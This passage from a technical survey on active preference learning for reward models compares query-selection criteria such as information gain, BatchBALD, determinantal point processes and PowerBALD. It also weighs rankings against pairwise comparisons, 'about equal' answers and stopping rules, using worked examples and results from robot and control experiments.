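| Experiment | Questions about | Reward used for | Random seeds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Trajectories with 15 normally distributed features | Trajectories with 10 of those features close to −1 or +1 | 50 | Log-likelihood and $\rho$-projection each did best on their own metric, and both beat information gain on both metrics |
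| Assistive feeding | One make of robot arm placing a spoon | Another make of arm | 100 | All three versions beat information gain on all three metrics |
| Reddit comments | A forum for veterinary questions | A forum for philosophy questions | 50 | Log-likelihood did best on both metrics, and $\rho$-projection also beat information gain on both |

The Reddit result contradicts the expectation that a criterion matched to a metric should do best on that metric. $\rho$-projection led on its own metric after a few questions, but log-likelihood overtook it as more were asked. Ellis and colleagues suggest that the cause may be choosing one question at a time, or that some alignment functions may suit some domains better. The experiment used real comments, but the preferences came from randomly drawn weights on features such as sentiment, readability and relevance.

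The experiments also gave the new criteria an advantage, because their alignment functions could use examples from the setting where the reward would be applied, while information gain about $w$ cannot. The results therefore show the value of knowing the later setting, but not whether the new criteria use that knowledge better than EPIG would. The synthetic experiment also doesn't test the case where some weights are irrelevant, since all 15 features have practically the same variance in both settings.

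### The case for learning all the parameters

Measuring information about $w$ doesn't require a test distribution, which helps if the reward is later used in a different setting. Suppose the robot moves to a home where the cat is always in the way, so that every pair of runs differs in both speed and distance from the cat. The question about the cat now provides 0.15 bits of predictive information, up from 0.0015 and the same as the question about speed. A robot that chose its questions by EPIG for the first home would have given the question about the cat low priority, and the user might no longer be available to answer it.

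Researchers who propose narrower targets recognise this risk. Lindner and colleagues say that IDRL might not be the best way to learn a reward model that generalises, because it aims for a good policy in a single environment. Giordani and colleagues warn that their method may learn less accurate preferences for groups that are rare in the target population.

Exact weights would be enough for every later task, but approximate weights may not be. Wilde and colleagues took many imperfect estimates of a user's weights and tested them in driving situations not used for learning. An estimate's performance in the original situation predicted its performance in the new ones, with a correlation of 0.92. The error in the weights predicted it much less well, with a correlation of 0.28. For the mobile robot, neither measure predicted performance on new routes. Its features described particular areas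 of a building, so learning to choose a good path on one route gave too little information about the areas that mattered on another.

A system can also score questions by parameter information while varying the situations they cover. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025) samples possible reward weights, works out how a robot would behave under each, and designs new environments in which to compare these behaviours. It reports faster learning and better performance in unfamiliar environments than earlier methods. A later version, *CRED* (2026), still chooses questions by their mutual information with the weights. Scoring by parameter information can't make up for questions that cover too narrow a range of situations for some features to vary.

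When the goal is clear, a criterion designed for it can help. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which uses expert demonstrations instead of comparisons, presents one criterion for learning the reward and another for producing a good policy. In small grid worlds, each criterion matched or beat earlier methods at the goal it was designed for.

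## How should several comparisons be chosen at once?

Every criterion so far, whether it targets the weights, later answers or the best policy, scores one question at a time, so each answer must arrive before the next question is chosen. This wastes time when the reward model takes a long time to retrain, or when many people could answer in parallel. *Stochastic Batch Acquisition for Deep Active Learning* (Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a project that hires hundreds of annotators. Single users can lose patience too. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) notes that participants in an earlier study complained about how slowly the robot produced its questions.

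The system can instead choose a batch of queries to send out together and update its beliefs after receiving all the answers. Bıyık and Sadigh recommend splitting a batch among several people only when the system doesn't need to learn one particular person's preferences.

### Why the top-scoring queries make a poor batch

The simplest way to choose ten comparisons at once is to score every candidate separately and take the ten with the highest scores. But similar comparisons have similar scores, so the top ten may be near-copies of one another.

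Query B from the earlier comparison of four queries shows how adding separate scores can overstate the value of asking several queries. There are two equally likely hypotheses, and the user picks the first option with probability 0.95 under one and 0.05 under the other, so one answer is worth 0.71 bits. Suppose the system asks B twice and any mistakes are independent. The two answers agree 90.5 per cent of the time, which leaves the system 99.7 per cent sure of one hypothesis. Otherwise they disagree and the system is back at 50–50. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.12 bits, so the two answers together are worth 0.88 bits, only 0.17 more than one answer. Adding their separate scores would give 1.43 bits, although there was only 1 bit to learn.

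Repeating a comparison is less wasteful when people answer less reliably. If the choice probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27, the first answer provides 0.16 bits and a repeat adds 0.13, because there is a good chance the first answer was a mistake. Duplicates are therefore most wasteful for easy questions, which information gain tends to favour.

In *BatchBALD*, Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019) tested an extreme case with images of handwritten digits. They included each training image three times, with slight random differences, and used a neural network to choose ten images at a time for labelling. Choosing the ten with the highest information gain worked worse than choosing at random.

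Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues attribute the failure to outdated scores. If the system added the top ten items one by one and retrained after each, the ranking would keep changing. In their tests on digits, the initial ranking matched later rankings steadily less well, especially for the items that had scored highest.

### Scoring the batch as a whole

Joint information gain treats the batch as one large question with a compound answer. For $n$ queries it is

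$$I(w;y_1,\dots,y_n \mid Q_1,\dots,Q_n) = H(y_1,\dots,y_n) - \sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_w\left[H(y_i \mid Q_i,w)\right],$$

where the first term is also conditional on the queries. The choice noise of the separate queries adds up because, once $w$ is known, one answer says nothing about the next. The answer entropies do not add up, because answers that depend on the same weights are correlated. For two copies of query B, the joint answer entropy is 1.45 bits instead of 2. Subtracting 0.57 bits of noise leaves 0.88.

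The first term covers every combination of answers, and $n$ two-option queries have $2^n$ combinations, so ten queries have 1,024 and twenty have more than a million. The number of possible batches grows even faster. Biyik and colleagues calculate that there are about $2.25\times10^{16}$ ways to choose ten queries from only 200 candidates.

BatchBALD starts with the highest-scoring query, then repeatedly adds the query that increases the joint information most, which avoids searching through every possible batch. Suppose query B, which is about speed, is already in the batch, and the pool also contains a question about the sleeping cat with choice probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20. If the robot's beliefs about speed and the cat are independent, the question about the cat adds its full 0.28 bits to the batch. A second copy of B would add only 0.17 bits, so BatchBALD chooses the question about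 the cat.

To score candidates efficiently, BatchBALD keeps a table with a row for each combination of answers to the queries already in the batch and a column for each posterior sample. Each entry is the probability of that combination under that sample. To score a candidate, it multiplies the entries by the candidate's choice probabilities and averages over the samples. Each added query doubles the number of rows. With 100 samples and 500,000 candidates, choosing the tenth query takes about 51 billion multiplications, whereas scoring all the candidates separately requires computing 50 million choice probabilities.

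When the table of label combinations becomes too large, BatchBALD estimates the joint entropy from 10,000 sampled combinations. For images of digits, which have ten possible labels, it switched to sampling after about four images. Thirteen two-option comparisons have only 8,192 combinations, so the exact calculation remains practical for larger batches of comparisons.

The number of posterior samples also limits the information estimate. An estimate based on 100 samples treats them as the only possible hypotheses, so it can't exceed $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$ bits. Once a batch's estimate approaches that limit, further queries appear to add almost nothing. *PowerEvaluationBALD* (2021) notes that BatchBALD needs many samples, whereas selecting queries by their separate scores can benefit from having few, because noisy scores make the batch more varied.

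On the ordinary digit dataset, with batches of ten, BatchBALD needed a median of 90 labels to reach 90 per cent accuracy and 200 to reach 95 per cent. Choosing the top-scoring images instead required 120 and 250. BatchBALD's results were close to those from choosing one image at a time, and were only slightly worse with batches of 40. On a harder collection of photographs, the saving was proportionally smaller, with BatchBALD needing 1,170 labels instead of 1,330 to reach 59 per cent accuracy. None of these tests involved preferences.

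### What greedy selection guarantees

Joint information has diminishing returns in a fixed batch, meaning that a query never adds more to a batch than to a smaller one contained within it. A new query adds the entropy of its answer, given the other answers in the batch, minus its choice noise. The noise doesn't depend on the rest of the batch, and the entropy cannot increase, on average, as the batch grows.

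This property limits how far the greedy method can fall behind. Let $I^*$ be the joint information of the best batch of $n$ queries, and let $I_j$ be that of the greedy batch after $j$ steps. Adding all $n$ queries of the best batch to the greedy one would bring the total to at least $I^*$. Because of diminishing returns, at least one of those queries must add $(I^*-I_j)/n$ or more by itself, and the greedy choice is at least as good. Each step therefore closes at least $1/n$ of the remaining shortfall, and after $n$ steps

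$$I_n \ge \left(1-\left(1-\tfrac1n\right)^n\right)I^* \ge \left(1-\tfrac1e\right)I^*.$$

The greedy batch provides at least 63 per cent as much information as the best batch of the same size if the answers are independent given $w$ and the system calculates joint information exactly.

The actual loss can be much smaller. Suppose a user who never makes mistakes prefers some speed between 0 and 10 m/s, with all speeds equally likely. Each comparison of two speeds shows which side of their midpoint the preferred speed lies on. For a batch of two comparisons, the greedy method first chooses a midpoint of 5 m/s, then one of either 2.5 or 7.5 m/s, which gives 1.5 bits in total. The best pair of midpoints, 3.3 and 6.7 m/s, gives 1.58 bits, so the greedy batch gives 95 per cent of the information available from two comparisons.

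The guarantee does not cover questions that depend on earlier answers because, as in the toy robot example, a surprising answer can make the next question more valuable. The value of a fixed batch is averaged over the possible answers, so it doesn't show this effect. When the robot is 90 per cent sure its user likes speed, the first copy of its question provides 0.059 bits on average and a second copy adds 0.053. The second copy adds only 0.025 bits after the expected answer, but 0.115 after the surprising one.

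That was the flaw in the early guarantee from Bıyık and colleagues. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* states that greedy selection by information gain is not guaranteed to come within any constant factor of the best adaptive strategy. The appendix to *BatchBALD* applies the 63 per cent bound to a whole sequence of batches under idealised conditions, arguing that a query's information falls as the training data grow. It does fall on average, but not after every answer.

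Bıyık notes that volume removal does have diminishing returns after every possible answer, but its guarantee is the uninformative one described earlier. The criterion of Ellis and colleagues has a guarantee of this kind only if the designer's alignment objective also has diminishing returns after every possible answer. They say that common criteria in reward learning do not.

### What larger batches cost

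Even the best batch can be much less informative than the same number of questions asked one at a time. For the user with a preferred speed, a system that waits for each answer can halve the remaining range every time, so ten comparisons provide 10 bits. Ten comparisons fixed in advance can divide the range into only 11 parts, so they provide at most $\log_2 11 \approx 3.5$ bits. The table shows the options in between.

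| Grouping of ten comparisons | Updates | Most information possible |
|---|---|---|
| One batch of ten | 1 | 3.5 bits |
| Two batches of five | 2 | 5.2 bits |
| Five batches of two | 5 | 7.9 bits |
| One at a time | 10 | 10 bits |

A single batch would need 1,023 comparisons to provide 10 bits. The loss is this large because all the questions are about the same number. If the system instead had to learn whether ten unrelated weights were positive or negative, a batch of ten questions, one about each weight, could provide all 10 bits. Large batches therefore work best when the system has many separate things to learn.

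Bıyık and Sadigh prove a worst-case bound for volume removal, under which choosing queries in batches of $b$ may take $b$ times as many queries as choosing them one at a time. The bound is pessimistic because the proof assumes that only the best query in each batch contributes anything. In simulated driving, Bıyık and colleagues varied the batch size and found that larger batches required more queries but less time to generate each one. They suggest starting with small batches, when each answer can make the most difference, and using larger ones later.

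### Cheaper methods for preference batches

Robotics researchers developed several methods that avoid calculating joint information. Bıyık and Sadigh introduced most of them with volume removal, and Biyik and colleagues later switched to information gain. The system first scores a large pool of pairs separately and keeps the best 200. It then represents each pair by its feature difference $\Delta$, treats pairs with similar differences as similar questions, and uses one of the following methods to select a varied batch of ten:

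- **Medoids:** The system divides the 200 pairs into ten clusters and takes the most central pair of each. An average of the cluster would not work, because there may be no two trajectories with exactly that feature difference.
- **Boundary medoids:** The system first discards every pair that isn't on the outer boundary of the set, then clusters the rest. This spreads the batch out further.
- **Successive elimination:** The system finds the two most similar pairs, removes the one with the lower score, and repeats this until ten remain.
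- **Determinantal point process:** This is a probability distribution over batches that favours high scores and low similarity. The system looks for the most probable batch.

Bıyık, Anari and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes*, introduced the last method to this problem. Let $q_i$ be the score of query $i$, and let $S_{ij}$ measure similarity, from near 0 for very different queries to 1 for identical ones. In its simplest form, the method builds a matrix with entries $L_{ij} = q_iS_{ij}q_j$ and gives each batch a probability proportional to the determinant of its part of the matrix. For two queries this is

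$$\det L = q_1^2q_2^2\left(1-S_{12}^2\right).$$

Two near-copies of query B, with a similarity of 0.99, have a determinant of 0.005. Query B and the weaker question about the cat, with a similarity of 0.2, have a determinant of 0.038, so this batch scores about seven times as high. D-optimality also uses a determinant to account for overlap, but its determinant measures information about the weights directly. In this method, the designer chooses the similarity function, and exact duplicates always score zero, even if people answer so unreliably that a repeat would be useful.

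Finding the most probable batch is NP-hard, so Biyik and colleagues build it greedily. They compared the methods on five simulated tasks, including driving, tossing an object and landing a spacecraft. For each task, they generated 100 random reward functions and simulated a user for each one. Each user answered 60 questions (90 for the spacecraft task) in batches of ten. They measured how closely the estimated weights matched the true ones throughout learning.

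The determinantal method beat all the others in four tasks (p < 0.005), and successive elimination did best at landing the spacecraft. Successive elimination came second overall, followed by a direct search for the batch with the most joint information, boundary medoids, medoids and the top ten scores. The direct search used simulated annealing, which makes random changes to a batch and accepts harmful changes less often as it goes on. The researchers gave it only as much time as the slowest of the other methods.

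These results show that variety matters, but they do not show that the determinantal method is better than greedy selection by joint information, which was not in the comparison. An ordinary computer could easily have run greedy selection with only 200 candidates and 1,000 samples, since choosing the tenth query would take about 200 million multiplications. The simulated users also never made mistakes, which made repeated questions as wasteful as they could be.

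The way the candidates are prepared also has weaknesses. Keeping only the 200 highest-scoring questions can discard one like the question about the cat, which is valuable because it differs from the rest. The distance between feature differences can also miss duplicates that present the same two options in the opposite order, because swapping the options changes $\Delta$ to $-\Delta$. Using the smaller of the distances to $\Delta$ and $-\Delta$ would fix this.

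Generating batches took 2.9 to 3.7 seconds per query, compared with 36 to 146 seconds for an older method that designs each query individually. Most of that difference may come from the older method's search over a continuous space of trajectories. Choosing one query at a time from the same pool would probably take about half a minute per query, since a batch of ten took that long in total. In a simple test where the system could set the features directly, Bıyık found that choosing one at a time needed fewer queries than successive elimination, which needed fewer than random selection.

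### Adding randomness

A still cheaper method draws the batch at random, giving higher-scoring queries a higher chance. In the version called PowerBALD, the probability of drawing query $i$ is

$$P(i) = \frac{I_i^{\,a}}{\sum_j I_j^{\,a}},$$

where $I_i$ is its separate information gain, and the system never draws the same query twice. An exponent of $a = 0$ gives random selection, and a very large one gives the top scores. The exponent matters in a large pool. If 1 per cent of the pairs are worth 0.5 bits and the rest are worth 0.01, drawing in proportion to the score ($a = 1$) selects a nearly worthless pair two thirds of the time. With $a = 2$, this falls to 4 per cent.

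Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues justify the method by noting that scores go out of date as the comparisons in a batch are answered. Drawing from this distribution is mathematically the same as adding noise of a particular shape to the logarithm of each score and taking the highest results. The noise represents the unknown changes that the other answers will cause. The researchers also tried a version that uses only the ranking of the scores, which is safer when the scores are unreliable.

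The method took 0.2 seconds to choose 10 images from a pool of 10,000, as fast as taking the top scores, while BatchBALD took more than nine minutes. To choose 500 images, the method still took 0.2 seconds, while BatchBALD took over eight hours. On a digit dataset with repeated images, PowerBALD learned almost as well as BatchBALD, and did better after the researchers tuned the exponent, even though BatchBALD used smaller batches.

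That dataset suits random selection because it repeats every image equally often, so a small random batch is unlikely to include two copies of the same image. A preference pool can be much more uneven. If a pool contains 1,000 near-copies of query B and ten other queries worth 0.5 bits each, drawing in proportion to the score selects a copy of B more than 99 per cent of the time. Removing near-duplicates first, or using a method that measures similarity, would prevent this.

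## What is gained by offering more options or asking for a ranking?

The system can show a person more than two options and ask for the best one or a full ranking, instead of sending out several pairs together. Both kinds of answer have more than two possible values, so they can carry more than one bit.

### The score for larger questions

The score is still answer entropy minus expected choice noise. If the person picks the best of $K$ options, let $p_k(w)$ be the Boltzmann probability of picking option $k$ and $\bar p_k$ its average over the posterior. Then

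$$I(w;y \mid Q) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bar p_k\log_2\bar p_k + \mathbb{E}_w\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k(w)\log_2 p_k(w)\right].$$

For rankings, the usual choice is the Plackett–Luce model, which *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) applies to ranked responses from language models. In this model, a person picks the best option, then the best of the rest, and so on. If $\xi_{(1)}$ is the option ranked first and $\xi_{(K)}$ the one ranked last, the probability of the ranking is

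$$P(\xi_{(1)} \succ \dots \succ \xi_{(K)} \mid Q,w) = \prod_{k=1}^{K-1}\frac{e^{\beta R_w(\xi_{(k)})}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{\beta R_w(\xi_{(j)})}}.$$

With two options this is the Bradley–Terry model again. The score sums over all $K!$ possible rankings instead of $K$ possible choices.

An answer can't carry more information than its entropy, so a best-of-$K$ choice gives at most $\log_2 K$ bits and a ranking of $K$ options gives at most $\log_2(K!)$ bits. The table lists both limits. It also shows how much information each format gives when the options are nearly tied, as a multiple of what a pair would give.

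| Options | Ceiling, best choice | Ceiling, ranking | Near-ties, best choice | Near-ties, ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.6 bits | 2.6 bits | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 2 bits | 4.6 bits | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| 6 | 2.6 bits | 9.5 bits | 1.7 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 3.3 bits | 21.8 bits | 1.8 | 14.1 |

The last two columns come from extending the small-uncertainty formula. Suppose the options' rewards are independent, each with a small variance $v$, and $\beta = 1$. Each option is then chosen with probability about $1/K$, and the choice depends on how far each reward lies from the average of the set. That difference has variance $v(1-1/K)$, so the best-of-$K$ choice gives about $\tfrac12v(1-1/K)$ nats. For any $K$, this is at most twice the $\tfrac14v$ nats from a pair. The information from a ranking is the sum of the same expression over set sizes from $K$ down to 2, so it grows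 roughly in proportion to $K$.

*PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018) proves that when people name only the winner of each set, the number of questions needed to find the best item in the worst case is of the same order for sets of any size as for pairs. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) shows the same for ranking all the items, and also shows that asking for the top $m$ in order cuts the number of questions by a factor of about $m$.

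### Why real gains fall short

A ranking gives far less information than its maximum when the options differ in only one respect. Suppose a user who never errs ranks four speeds by how close they are to a preferred speed. The order changes only where the preferred speed crosses the midpoint between two of the four. There are six midpoints, so only seven of the 24 orders can occur, and the ranking gives at most 2.8 bits instead of 4.6.

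An extra option can even make a best-of-$K$ question less informative. In the toy example where a user either likes or dislikes speed, with a reward gap of +3 or −3 between a fast run and a slow one, the answer gave 0.72 bits. If the robot adds a run with a reward halfway between the two, both kinds of user pick it 18 per cent of the time. That answer gives no information about the user's taste, so the score drops to 0.60 bits. A ranking of all three gives 0.77 bits, because it still includes the order of the fast and slow runs.

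Mistakes also accumulate down a ranking. If four options have rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0 and $\beta = 1$, a person puts the best one first 64 per cent of the time but gets the whole order right only 31 per cent of the time. The model assumes that people take as much care over the last places as over the first. Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Few to Rank Many*, keep the sets small because people cannot judge many choices well.

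A larger question also takes longer to answer, so information per minute is a fairer measure than information per question. Suppose there are four routes and four equally likely kinds of user, each of which gives one route a reward of 3 and the others 0. The times in the table are based on users spending ten seconds watching each route and five seconds on each pick.

| Question | Information | Time | Information per minute |
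|---|---|---|---|
| One pair | 0.36 bits | 25 s | 0.87 bits |
| Two pairs, covering all four routes | 0.72 bits | 50 s | 0.87 bits |
| Best of four | 1.24 bits | 45 s | 1.65 bits |
| Ranking of four | 1.38 bits | 55 s | 1.51 bits |

Pairwise questions do badly because half of them leave out the user's favourite route. Asking for a ranking gives the most information per question, but asking for the best of four gives more per minute because users are indifferent between the routes they rank below their favourite.

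For the same viewing time, a ranking always gives at least as much information as separate pairs if the Plackett–Luce model is right. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) points out that, under this model, a ranking contains independent comparisons of any pairs that don't share an option. A ranking of four therefore includes all the information from two such pairs, but takes one more pick. If options take a long time to watch or read, that extra pick adds relatively little time.

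### Searching for a good set

The number of possible sets grows very quickly with $K$. From 100 items, a system can form 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and about 17 trillion sets of ten, so it can't score them all.

*Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (2021) asks people to rank six trajectories out of 1,000, which allows about 1.4 quadrillion sets. The system searches them by simulated annealing, with ten searches running in parallel for 30 steps each. Each step proposes replacing one trajectory in the set. To score a set, the system draws 100 posterior samples $w_i$, simulates one ranking $y_i$ from each, and computes

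$$\hat I(Q) = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2\frac{P(y_i \mid Q,w_i)}{\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}P(y_i \mid Q,w_j)}, \qquad N = 100.$$

This avoids summing over all 720 possible rankings, but it makes the scores noisier. As with batches, an estimate from 100 samples can't exceed 6.6 bits, which is well below the 9.5-bit maximum for a ranking of six options.

Another approach is D-optimality, which maximises the determinant of an information matrix. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) uses it to choose which ready-made lists of answers people should rank. Thekumparampil and colleagues extend this to any set of $K$ items. They represent a set by the feature differences between all its pairs and look for the mix of sets that gives the largest determinant. At each step, their algorithm draws up to 100,000 random sets, scores each by how fast it would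 raise the logarithm of the determinant, and gives the highest-scoring set more weight. A set's score is the sum of its pairs' scores, so with 100 items the algorithm calculates 4,950 pair scores and reuses them for every set.

This saves a lot of computation, but like the simplified D-optimal rule for pairs, it does not account for how predictable each answer is. The algorithm also fixes the mix before anyone answers.

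In tests on question-answering datasets, the chosen sets produced more accurate rankings than random sets did. Larger sets also improved accuracy for the same number of questions. However, the comparison was based on the number of questions, not the effort needed to answer them. In the tests with the largest sets, the answers came from existing rankings without added noise, so they could not become less reliable as the rankings got longer.

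### Letting people answer "about equal"

For pairs, a system can add a third answer instead of a third option. Bıyık and colleagues model this with a minimum perceivable difference, $\delta \ge 0$. If $g_w$ is the reward gap between $A$ and $B$, and $S$ is the logistic function, then with $\beta = 1$

$$P(A) = S(g_w-\delta), \qquad P(B) = S(-g_w-\delta), \qquad P(\text{equal}) = (e^{2\delta}-1)\,P(A)\,P(B).$$

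The three probabilities add up to 1, so the probability of "about equal" also equals $S(g_w+\delta)-S(g_w-\delta)$. It peaks where the gap is zero and falls off on both sides. With $\delta = 1$, it is 0.46 at a gap of 0, 0.22 at a gap of 2 and 0.04 at a gap of 4. With a linear reward, an ordinary choice shows which side of the plane $w \cdot \Delta = 0$ the weights are probably on, while "about equal" shows that they are probably close to the plane.

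In the earlier speed example, a user whose preferred speed is exactly 5 m/s has no preference between 4 and 6 m/s. An "about equal" option lets the user say so, which a forced choice doesn't. With $\delta = 1$, the system expects this answer only 5 per cent of the time, but if the user gives it, the standard deviation of the system's estimate falls from 2.9 to 0.48 m/s. Adding the option raises the question's expected information gain from 0.88 to 1.02 bits, above the 1-bit limit for any two-answer question.

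Adding "about equal" as an answer does not make it worthwhile to compare nearly identical options. For 4.9 against 5.1 m/s, the information gain rises only from 0.19 to 0.23 bits, because users with quite different preferred speeds would often call that pair about equal.

Bıyık and colleagues tested adding an "about equal" answer with 100 simulated users in each of four tasks, including driving and reaching past obstacles. It consistently reduced the number of wrong answers and sped up learning. Part of the reduction in wrong answers follows directly from the model. At a gap of 1, a user who must choose picks the worse option 27 per cent of the time. When "about equal" is allowed and $\delta = 1$, the user picks the worse option 12 per cent of the time and answers "about equal" 38 per cent of the time.

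The researchers compared a system that learned from "about equal" answers with one that discarded them, to find out whether the benefit came only from avoiding mistakes. Using the answers improved learning in three tasks and made little difference in the fourth. In another test, each user had a different $\delta$ between 0 and 2, which the system had to learn along with the weights. It learned more slowly than when it knew $\delta$, but faster than with forced choices. The simulated users followed the assumed model exactly, and the study's human participants had to choose one of the two options, so these results don't show how people would use the "about equal" answer.

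### Learning several people's rewards

Rankings can reveal differences between people that anonymous pairwise answers hide. Suppose a robot can put a banana on any of three shelves. Half the users prefer the top shelf, then the middle, then the bottom, and the other half have the reverse order. Every pairwise comparison splits 50–50, as it would if all the users were indifferent. But if the users rank all three shelves without mistakes, only two of the six possible orders appear, which shows that there are two groups.

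*Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* uses this to learn $M$ separate reward functions and how common each one is, without knowing who gave which answer. With unlimited rankings of $K$ options, the system can almost always identify them if

$$M \le \left\lfloor\frac{K-2}{2}\right\rfloor!$$

Rankings of six items are therefore enough for two reward functions, and rankings of eight items are enough for six reward functions. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary. In one simulation with five reward functions, choosing rankings of six items by information gain still worked much better than choosing them at random or by volume removal.

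The researchers also tested the method on people. In one study, 24 participants ranked clips of a simulated spacecraft after the system randomly told them to value either a soft landing or a long flight, without revealing the instruction to the learning algorithm. When queries were chosen by information gain, the algorithm needed only nine or ten rankings to match its accuracy after 15 random ones. In the other study, 13 pairs of people ranked videos of a real robot putting a banana on a shelf, and the saving was only about 10 per cent. Both studies compared well-chosen rankings with random ones, so they don't show how much rankings improve on pairwise comparisons.

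### Pairs against rankings in practice

Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, made that comparison using an AI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, in place of a person. It judged images of a simulated robot arm by how far the arm had got with its task. In each of 182 training rounds, the system sent GPT-5.6 Luna four random sets of images. One version of the system learned from the full ranking with the Plackett–Luce model, and another split each ranking into all its pairs. The table shows the trained robot's average success rate over five runs, in per cent.

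| Answers used | Images per set | Open a drawer | Close a door | Press a button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single choices | 2 | 89 | 39 | 38 |
| Full rankings | 3 | 74 | 40 | 22 |
| Full rankings | 4 | 86 | 48 | 41 |
| Full rankings | 5 | 81 | 54 | 26 |
| Rankings split into pairs | 3 | 83 | 44 | 36 |
| Rankings split into pairs | 4 | 84 | 52 | 45 |
| Rankings split into pairs | 5 | 89 | 47 | 7 |

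Neither longer rankings nor the full ranking model had a consistent advantage, although a ranking of five options implies ten pairwise comparisons. Results varied so much between runs, with standard errors of up to 22 percentage points, that the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The largest difference between the two ways of using rankings, 26 versus 7 per cent, was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

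Using fewer, larger questions did not clearly work either. With one ranking of three images per round, the robot opened the drawer 49 per cent of the time after 182 requests, compared with 89 per cent after 728 single choices. In two of the five runs, its success rate was 15 per cent or lower. The sets were random, so the experiment did not test whether rankings would do better if the system chose the sets by information gain.

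Splitting rankings into pairs is riskier for a system that relies on its posterior than for one that only needs the best-fitting reward. A ranking of four items implies six comparisons, but these are not independent. For near-ties, treating them as independent overstates the information by 57 per cent, so the posterior becomes overconfident and the system may choose its next questions badly. Katkuri and colleagues report, however, that Lee, Yi and Oh got better results from a method that splits rankings than from the full model.

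### Paying for questions and knowing when to stop

Bıyık and colleagues choose the question with the highest value of $I(w;y \mid Q) - c(Q)$ and stop when this is negative for every question. Here $c(Q)$ is a penalty for asking the question, in the same units as information, and it can depend on the number of options. In the four-route example, the ranking gives 0.15 bits more than the best-of-four choice but takes ten seconds longer, so it is the better question if the penalty for each extra second of the user's time is less than about 0.015 bits.

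Cost can also reflect how hard a question is to understand. If $\Delta_i$ is the largest feature difference between two options in absolute value, Bıyık and colleagues use

$$c(Q) = \epsilon - |\Delta_i| + \max_{j\neq i}|\Delta_j|.$$

This favours pairs that differ mainly in one feature, which are easier to interpret. It also penalises pairs with large differences that cancel out, even though these can be the most informative later in learning.

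The constant $\epsilon$ has to convert effort into bits. It was set by simulating 100 users, finding the point where each user's estimated weights had almost stopped improving, and calculating the value that would make the system stop there. With the average of these values, the rule stopped close to the best time for 100 new users. It also worked when every question took the same effort.

They present a proof that the rule is optimal. They argue that if no question is worth asking now, later questions will be worth even less, so a longer series can't be worth asking either. But this assumes diminishing returns after every answer, the same assumption that undermined their guarantee for greedy selection.

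The robot that is 90 per cent sure its user likes speed provides a counterexample. Suppose it has only one question, with a penalty of 0.065 bits each time it asks. The question is expected to yield 0.059 bits, so under the rule the robot stops. But if it asks anyway and gets the surprising answer, which has a probability of 32 per cent, asking again is expected to yield 0.115 bits. Asking once, and a second time only after a surprise, therefore has an expected net gain of 0.01 bits. The loss from stopping is small here, and a system could reduce such losses by looking two questions ahead before it stops.

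## Does it save labels in robot and control tasks?

In robot and control tasks, a system usually learns more from questions chosen by expected information gain than from the same number chosen by volume removal. The advantage over random questions is less consistent, ranging from large for some reward models to close to zero for others. Most of the answers behind these results came from simulated users.

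### Simulated users

In 2019, Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal on four simulated tasks: an abstract linear system, a car driving near another car, a robot tossing an object towards baskets, and a Fetch robot arm reaching past an obstacle. In the last three tasks, the reward was a weighted sum of four hand-designed features. For the car, these were its position in the lane, speed, heading and closeness to the other car.

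They drew 100 random weight vectors of length 1 to stand for 100 users, and each criterion chose its questions from a pool of 500,000 random trajectory pairs. They measured learning by alignment, the cosine of the angle between the true weights $w$ and the weights the system considers plausible, averaged over 100 posterior samples:

$$m = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\frac{w\cdot w_i}{\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert w_i\rVert}.$$

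Alignment is 1 when every sample points in the right direction and averages about zero when the samples are unrelated to the truth. It rose faster with information gain than with volume removal in all four tasks.

The researchers repeated the test in three of the tasks, searching the continuous space of trajectories instead of a fixed pool. This was a fairer test for volume removal, whose earlier successes came from this kind of search, but information gain still performed better.

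The simulated users also made the fewest mistakes on questions chosen by information gain, especially early on. They made slightly more on random questions and many more on those chosen by volume removal. But the learning curves compared only information gain and volume removal, so they don't show how many labels either method saves over random selection.

These users were quite unreliable. Each feature had a variance of 1 across the pool and $\beta$ was 1, so the reward gap in a random pair had a standard deviation of about 1.4. If the gaps were roughly normal, a user would pick the worse trajectory in about 27 per cent of random pairs. That much noise favours a criterion that accounts for it.

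### The 2019 user study

Bıyık and colleagues then recruited 15 people for the driving and tossing simulations and 12 for a real Fetch robot. Each participant first ranked the features in plain language, to encourage consistent answers. They then answered 30 questions in random order, 15 chosen by information gain and 15 by volume removal, without knowing which method had produced each question.

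| Measure | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "It was easy to choose", rated from 1 to 7 after each question | All three | Higher for information gain (p < 0.005) |
| Number of questions whose options the person could not tell apart | Driving, tossing | Lower for information gain (p < 0.05 for driving, p < 0.005 for tossing) |
| Preference between the best trajectories under the two learned rewards, rated from 1 to 7 | Driving, tossing | In favour of information gain (p < 0.05 in both) |

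The last row is the most relevant to saving labels because it compares what the robot learned from 15 answers of each kind. The researchers skipped this comparison for the Fetch robot because computing its best trajectory would have taken too long. They had simplified that task by removing the speed feature and making the arm move straight to its final position.

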